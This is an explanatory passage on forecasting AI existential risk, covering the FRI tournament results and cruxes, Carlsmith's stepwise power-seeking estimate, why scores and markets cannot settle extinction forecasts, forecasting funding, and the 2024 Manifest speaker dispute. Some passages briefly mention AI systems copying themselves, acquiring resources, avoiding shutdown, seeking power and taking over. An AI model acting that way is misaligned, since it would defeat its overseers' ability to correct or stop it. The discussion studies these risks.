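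The two groups estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that would keep the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, participants argued online and held regular video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

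The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably isn't the main reason they disagree.

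The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their views about 2100. The one that would most reduce the disagreement between the sides was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world.

FRI illustrates the effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, whose disagreement on this question was typical. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. If it did not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake 15%, which FRI combined into about 22%.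 The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than at the start. FRI's own measure, which uses logarithms, puts the reduction at 5.35%.

No question could have done much better unless the participants expected to be badly surprised. A forecast of 0.1% already reflects everything the forecaster thinks might happen by 2030. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance that events would push her estimate above 1%, her estimate today would have to be more than 0.1%. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after a finding by METR, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. There would also be seventy years left after 2030 for things to go wrong. Several surprises together could move the participants much further, but they did not forecast what they would think in that case. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) continued the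 search in *Conditional Trees*, interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced another 75 questions.

Each side would change its estimates a lot if people it trusted changed their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if superforecasters as a group became more worried, and lower it to 0.02% if they didn't. The median concerned participant would drop to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates. This could be sensible, since such people would presumably have good reasons for changing their minds. But it means that views within each group are not independent, so eleven similar forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem.

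The two sides' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and added other bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics' median for at least one of these outcomes was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Because FRI changed both the period and the list of outcomes, it is unclear how much each change contributed. Other answers suggest that time matters a great deal. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, which would leave about four more centuries to notice dangers and correct mistakes.

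The sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, because many people live in remote places. That explains only a little of the gap, because when FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had been resolved. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. The experts had also given higher probabilities to the actual results on three other AI benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four, the experts gave the actual results an average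 probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

Yet the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also overestimated how far the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall, the experts by more.

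The average individual in either group did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. People's accuracy on these questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

The superforecasters' misses on AI are some reason to raise their risk estimates, since people who underestimate AI progress will probably expect AGI too late. The adjustment might bring them to about 1%, which was their median for extinction by 2100 when they assumed AGI by 2070. That is more than four times their original median but still well below the experts' figure. The rest of the gap is about what AI will do once it exists, and the benchmarks provide little evidence about that.

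### The case for each side

Superforecasters have repeatedly beaten other people at predicting world events, and most experts on AI have no such record. Superforecasters also start from history, in which predictions of the end of the world have always failed and large changes have usually taken longer than a few years. They distrust arguments with many steps, and arithmetic gives them some reason to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Hadshar lists the first four:

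- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
- It is much harder to build a version that does not seek power than one that does but looks attractive to use (40%).
- Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion (65%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives about 14%, and Carlsmith's remaining steps lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 to 5%. Someone who thought each of the four steps half as likely would get 0.8% instead of 14%. Two people who differ moderately about every step can therefore reach very different estimates, and no single piece of evidence will reconcile them.

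A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration went further, concluding that if a complicated argument cannot move intelligent people with good forecasting records even to 1% or 2%, it is probably not good enough. The commenter also suspected that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because their work would matter less if the risk were small.

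The concerned participants answered that survival has many steps too. Companies must resist pressure to move fast, researchers must learn to control systems more capable than themselves, and governments must cooperate. A failure at any one of these steps, they argued, would lead to disaster. They also disputed the sceptics' choice of historical comparison. Humans have survived every new technology so far, but their own arrival led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. A forecaster's estimate will be very low if it starts from new technologies and high if it starts from the arrival of a more intelligent species. Experience forecasting elections and wars does not show which comparison is better, and the superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions that resolved within two years.

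Both groups are also unusual. FRI recruited experts partly through existential-risk organisations and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already feared AI were therefore more likely to hear about the tournament, and perhaps more willing to spend months on it. Williams warns against treating even the biological experts as typical of their field, and the same caution applies to the AI experts.

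The superforecasters had earned that title on questions where expecting little change is usually right. They were better than the experts at reciprocal scoring, which meant predicting other participants' forecasts, and participants who did well at it tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. Many of them have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may just know each other's opinions.

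Some forecasters with strong records give high estimates of the risk. Samotsvety, Lifland's forecasting team, won the public forecasting contest INFER by wide margins in the early 2020s. In September 2022, while the XPT was under way, the team published a 32% chance of AGI within twenty years and, provided no other catastrophe came first, a 25% chance that AI with goals its makers did not intend would take over by 2100. Its AGI forecast was fairly close to that of the XPT's superforecasters, who used a different definition, but its estimate of the danger was far higher than theirs.

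Samotsvety's 25% can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, because people might survive an AI takeover. Even so, it is more than ten times the superforecasters' 2.13% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Samotsvety has close ties to effective altruism, so its members may have absorbed the same arguments as the AI experts. Its record, like the superforecasters', comes from short-range questions. Its estimate weakens the claim that good forecasters reject high estimates of AI risk, but it doesn't show that the high estimates are correct.

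*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, questions whether a single probability is the right answer. Suppose one side of a die has a star, two sides are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. CSET recommends reporting both ends of the range, because uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. A range would be a more honest summary of what the XPT found, but it would be harder to score, and a government would still have to decide how much to spend.

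### Why scores and markets cannot settle it

Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Waiting would not help much with forecasts of extinction, because they can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case the lower forecast always scores better. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 3% will have a Brier score of 0.0009 and one of 0.38% will have 0.000014, where lower is better, and a forecast of zero would beat both.

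Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be very weak evidence that the superforecasters were right. Someone who now thinks the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be right should raise the superforecasters' chance only to 50.7% if humanity survives. Forecasts of catastrophe are a little easier to test, because most people could survive one, but a century without an AI catastrophe would move the same person only from 50% to about 53%.

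Markets have a different problem, which is that nobody would be left to collect on a bet that humanity goes extinct. Suppose an exchange offers one contract that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2100 and another that pays $1 if it is not. A trade requires the two buyers to put up the dollar between them. The extinction contract is worth nothing if held to the end, even to someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely. At 4% interest, the survival contract is worth about 5.5 cents today to a trader who is certain of survival and 5.3 cents to one who gives extinction a 3% chance. The buyers would offer less than six cents in total, so nobody would trade.

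Manifold hosts markets on human extinction because its traders have only play money at stake. They can profit by selling their shares at a higher price before the deadline. The price therefore depends on what traders expect others to pay, and on how many of them trade to express a view rather than to profit.

A bet can avoid part of the problem if the sceptic pays first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on that date. Yudkowsky could therefore use the money before the disaster he feared, and Caplan will collect only if money is still useful.

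The bet is also a thirteen-year loan, so the chance of doom at which Yudkowsky breaks even depends on the interest rate he would otherwise pay. He receives $100 for certain and has to return twice as much if the world survives, so ignoring interest, he breaks even at a 50% chance of doom. If he could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, the promise to pay $200 in 2030 cost him only about $155 in 2017 money, and the break-even chance falls to 35%. At 4% it is 17%, and at about 5.5% it is zero, so someone with expensive debts could take Yudkowsky's side without believing in the danger at all. Caplan has to consider whether Yudkowsky will be able and willing to pay. Yudkowsky also said, half-jokingly, that he wanted Caplan to bet on humanity's survival because Caplan was known for never losing a public bet.

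The stakes are so small that the bet is better evidence of both men's sincerity than of their exact probabilities. A bet of the same design would be useless for choosing between the XPT's two medians. If it ran from now to 2100, the difference between a 3% and a 0.38% chance of extinction would change the fair interest rate by less than 0.04 percentage points a year.

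## How is the community tied to rationalists and effective altruists, and why did Manifest divide it?

Caplan and Yudkowsky bet their own money, but most organised forecasting about AI risk depends on grants. The largest grants have come from donors close to effective altruism who were already worried about AI, and many of the forecasters belong to the same social circles as these donors. The forecasters meet every year at Manifest, where a quarrel over speakers divided them in 2024.

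### Who pays for the forecasts

The biggest donor has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is also among the largest funders of AI safety research. FRI has received the most. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* lists better public policy and lower existential risk as the aims of the first large award. According to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute*, the second also covers early warning signs and the problems of forecasting such risks.

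| Recipient | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FRI, December 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $6,305,675 over three years |
| FRI, February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $10,080,000 over three years |
| Metaculus, April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,750,000 |
| Sage (forecasting software), May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $550,000 |
| Manifold | FTX Future Fund | $1.5 million |
| Manifold | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $340,000 |

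The figures for Metaculus and Sage come from Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus* (2024) and Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Forecasting"*. FRI also received $100,000 from Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk to help build a test of how well language models forecast (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*).

Manifold started with a small grant from Astral Codex Ten and later received a much larger one from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund closed, which left forecasters more dependent on Open Philanthropy. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The bankruptcy estate also tried to recover past donations, including about $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Manifest's venue, and related organisations.

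A donor that worries about AI and pays people to estimate the danger has an interest in the answer, because a high estimate would help justify its other grants. Open Philanthropy also employed Joe Carlsmith, whose 5% estimate is among the best known. The strongest evidence against crude bias is what FRI has published with this money. Its adversarial collaboration, held after the first large grant, reported the sceptics' 0.12% as prominently as the concerned group's 20%. FRI later reported that the experts, who were more worried about AI, had been no more accurate overall than the superforecasters. But a donor can influence the field without changing any forecast by choosing which questions to fund, since researchers with a grant to study extinction will spend less time on unemployment.

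Other critics doubt that the forecasts are worth the money. A trader who was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster for about a year argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that effective altruists had become enamoured of forecasting and had little to show for it. An FRI supporter replied that FRI's work, like that of the free statistics website Our World in Data, has real benefits that are hard to trace. Others pointed to what good forecasters did next. Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, and Joel Becker, who also once led Manifold's rankings, joined METR and worked on its studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. These careers suggest that forecasting attracts able people, though they might have done the same work without it.

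The main donor, Coefficient Giving, announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* dated 25 February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of the latest applicants than planned. It may still fund forecasting through its other programmes.

### Manifund

Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, also started Manifund, a charity that makes grants and tries out new ways of funding projects. It is now independent of Manifold. Some of its grants go through "regrantors", people with knowledge of a field who each receive a budget and decide how to spend it. A regrantor who works in AI safety can back a researcher within days, without waiting for a committee. The drawback is that much then depends on one person's judgement and contacts.

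Manifund has also experimented with impact certificates, which let investors profit from predicting which charitable projects will succeed, much as traders profit from correct predictions in a prediction market. Suppose a researcher needs $20,000 to test a method for detecting deception by AI systems. An investor pays for the work and receives a certificate. A year later, a charitable funder reviews the results and buys the certificate if it judges the project a success. If the investor thinks there is a 40% chance of selling the certificate for $60,000, and otherwise expects nothing, its expected value is 0.4 × $60,000, or $24,000. That is more than the $20,000 she would pay, so she should invest. At 30%, the expected value is $18,000, and she should decline.

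The scheme gives investors no extra financial reason to avoid projects that do harm, which matters in AI safety because research can backfire. An investor loses the same $20,000 whether the project achieves nothing or does serious harm. The funder can reduce the problem by refusing to reward projects that were reckless from the start, but only if investors believe it will refuse.

The AI organisations that Manifund supported in 2024 included PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Manifund was its fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts donations on a group's behalf and handles the money for it.

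### The festival

Manifest began on 22 September 2023 as a three-day gathering at Lighthaven, a former inn in Berkeley, and has returned there every June since. *Forecasting Festival hosted by Manifold* invited everyone in the forecasting, effective altruist and LessWrong communities. Manifest's *Special Guests* lists the heads of Polymarket and Kalshi, the election forecaster Nate Silver, and Hanson, Alexander and Yudkowsky.

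The second Manifest, on 7–9 June 2024, drew about 600 people, twice as many as the first, according to Kalshi's *Manifest Prediction Market Festival*. Saul Munn, Rachel Weinberg and Chen organised it for Manifold and Manifund. It ended ten days of events that began with LessOnline, a festival for rationalist bloggers. Guests gave talks during the day, and any ticket holder could add a session. In the evenings there was karaoke, wrestling and a night market. In 2025, visitors to the Manifest (2025) website could bet on whether each announced guest would turn up.

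Chen says in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024) that Manifest is mostly not an effective altruist event. He guesses that 15–25% of attendees would call themselves effective altruists, and says that the money came from tickets and corporate sponsors. But all three organisers had pledged to give part of their income to charity through an effective altruist organisation, and Manifold had taken $1.5 million from FTX's fund. Outsiders could therefore reasonably connect Manifest with effective altruism, even though no effective altruist donor had paid for the festival.

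### The 2024 dispute

The argument about speakers began before the festival. In August 2023, HuffPost reported that Richard Hanania, a writer on the first guest list, had published white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Another speaker withdrew because of him. Chen replied, in a message that Manifold (2023) made public, that Hanania had championed prediction markets, had worked with Manifold on a forecasting tournament, and deserved a second chance because he had publicly denounced his old views. Chen also urged the other speaker to come and argue.

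Before the 2024 festival, the organisers discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. They decided to balance them with guests whom Chen describes as "warm, kind and gracious", including Carlsmith and the AI researcher Katja Grace. On the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters objected in advance to Simone and Malcolm Collins, who campaign for higher birth rates. One said the couple had a "pro-eugenics" reputation. An organiser replied that their 2023 panel had been among the festival's best rated.

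On 16 June, a week after the festival, the Guardian published a report by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston that covered both the FTX estate's claim against Lightcone and the guests at Lighthaven's events. Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), written by an attendee, sets out how the Guardian described the speakers. The newspaper called Jonathan Anomaly, a former professor at Duke and Penn, a "eugenicist", and Hanson "misogynistic". It noted that the writer Razib Khan had once sent a letter to VDare, a white-nationalist website. It also repeated another journalist's accusations of racism and sexism against Brian Chau, who runs a group in favour of faster AI development.

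The Guardian's report contained errors, such as describing Manifund as a prediction market run by Manifold. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, said that it also misstated his legal role and who owned the company that held the property. Quillette complained that the Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections. Habryka also denied that FTX money had bought Lighthaven, disputing both the Guardian's report and the FTX estate's court complaint, which the newspaper had drawn on. Even if he was right about the purchase, the estate could still seek the return of money that FTX had given for other purposes. Habryka and the Guardian also disagreed about whether he had received a request for comment.

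None of these mistakes concerned the speakers' own words, and the festival's defenders confirmed several of the underlying facts. Quillette accepts that Anomaly wrote a paper called "Defending Eugenics", that Khan wrote to VDare, and that Hanania had been involved in white nationalism, but it disputes the conclusions drawn from these facts. It says Anomaly uses "eugenics" to mean voluntary choices such as screening embryos, while many readers will think of forced sterilisation. Hanania has apologised, and Quillette describes his current views as close to mainstream liberalism. The serious disagreement was therefore about whether people with these histories should be featured guests.

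Attendees disagreed about how much the controversial guests had affected the event. Chen published all 57 names from the festival's website and explained the invitations of seven people whom critics had singled out. A pseudonymous attendee wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the effect went well beyond those guests, because they had attracted others who came to talk about "human biodiversity". The term usually refers to claims that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, which critics call scientific racism. This attendee described people using coded remarks to see how receptive strangers were, but also found the crowd extremely friendly and would probably come again if the organisers toned down the guest list.

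A Black attendee commented on Chen's post that they had almost stayed away because of Hanania. At the festival, they overheard someone asking Hanania why minorities do badly in so many fields, which "did not feel great". They found many of the "edgy" guests kind and enjoyed the weekend overall. But they asked others not to treat discomfort with such speakers as a lack of curiosity, since the attendee had basic rights because of civil rights law, which Hanania criticises.

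Chen stood by every invitation. He had heard Anomaly speak about embryo screening and thought others would find it as interesting as he had. He had wanted Chau to debate Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, because he was unsure which of them was right about slowing AI down. Stephen Grugett, another of Manifold's founders, had invited Khan and the physicist Steve Hsu. The festival had guards, two people who took complaints from attendees, and a list of people barred for past misconduct. Chen also argued more generally that a prediction market needs people who disagree enough to bet against each other, and that meeting in person makes opponents seem more human to one another.

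That argument supports inviting people who hold unpopular views about AI or elections. It is weaker as a defence of any particular guest, because the people who stay away also have knowledge that others lack. A professional forecaster who ran an AI think tank told Chen that Manifest should have been an obvious event to attend, but that Hanania's presence ruled it out. The forecaster had at first misdescribed one of Hanania's essays and withdrew that example when others pointed out the error, but stood by a second complaint, about a tweet that seemed to call Black people animals. Hanania told another commenter that he had meant criminals and people who make excuses for them, and called the tweet unthinking.

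A defender of Hanania replied that Hanania also presents arguments for animal welfare and open borders to his right-leaning readers. If the forecaster would attend only without Hanania, the defender preferred that the forecaster stay away rather than use their standing to keep him out. One organiser was more conciliatory and said that Manifest was meant to be a festival, so they hoped someone would run a serious forecasting conference.

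Chen himself had worried about "evaporative cooling", in which provocative people drive away reasonable ones and the remaining crowd becomes more extreme. Nobody measured whether this happened. Attendees of the 2024 festival gave it an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it to a friend, but the organisers surveyed only people who came, so the score excludes anyone who had decided to stay away.

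The critics also worried about AI safety's reputation. Yudkowsky, Carlsmith, Grace and the researcher Ajeya Cotra were all on the 2024 guest list, so newspaper readers could easily associate their concerns about AI with other guests' views on race. Several effective altruists wanted their movement to keep its distance from the rationalists, and one said that a clearer separation in New York had made the local group more welcoming. A member of Lightcone's team asked what they should keep their distance from, since Lightcone had only rented Manifest a venue and Manifold's website worked the same whoever spoke at its festival. Habryka complicated Lightcone's case because he thought Manifest was great and worth subsidising, although he did not endorse everyone who rented the space. The effect on AI safety's reputation is unknown. Researchers who advise governments have the most to lose from such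 associations, whether or not they are fair.

The disagreement continued into 2025. In a comment on the podcast episode *Austin Chen on Winning and SBF*, one listener objected to Chen's describing critics as "more sensitive". The listener argued that racism harms people as well as offending them, and that they avoid places where they expect it. The listener also thought it odd that Chen had used Hanania's support for animal welfare as an example of his growth, since nobody had complained about how Hanania treated animals.

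### Manifest in 2025 and 2026

The organisers changed some of the staff but did not exclude all controversial guests. David Chee was head organiser in 2025, and Chen, one of the three main organisers the year before, was an adviser. The Manifest website again listed Hanania and Hsu among guests with "good odds" of coming, but not Anomaly, Khan, Chau or the Collinses. For the 2026 edition, on 12–14 June, *Come to Manifest 2026* (2026) promised "clear community guidelines" and "well-curated attendees" for 500 to 650 people. The organisers said past attendees valued both, and did not mention the dispute.

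Scott Alexander recalled on Astral Codex Ten that by 2026 the talk at the festival had become all about AI systems that make forecasts. One founder told him that his company's system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed him and asked whether it could do so again. The founder said no, because the system had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Prediction markets had meanwhile become a multi-billion-dollar industry, but Alexander could not remember whether anyone at the festival had talked about that.
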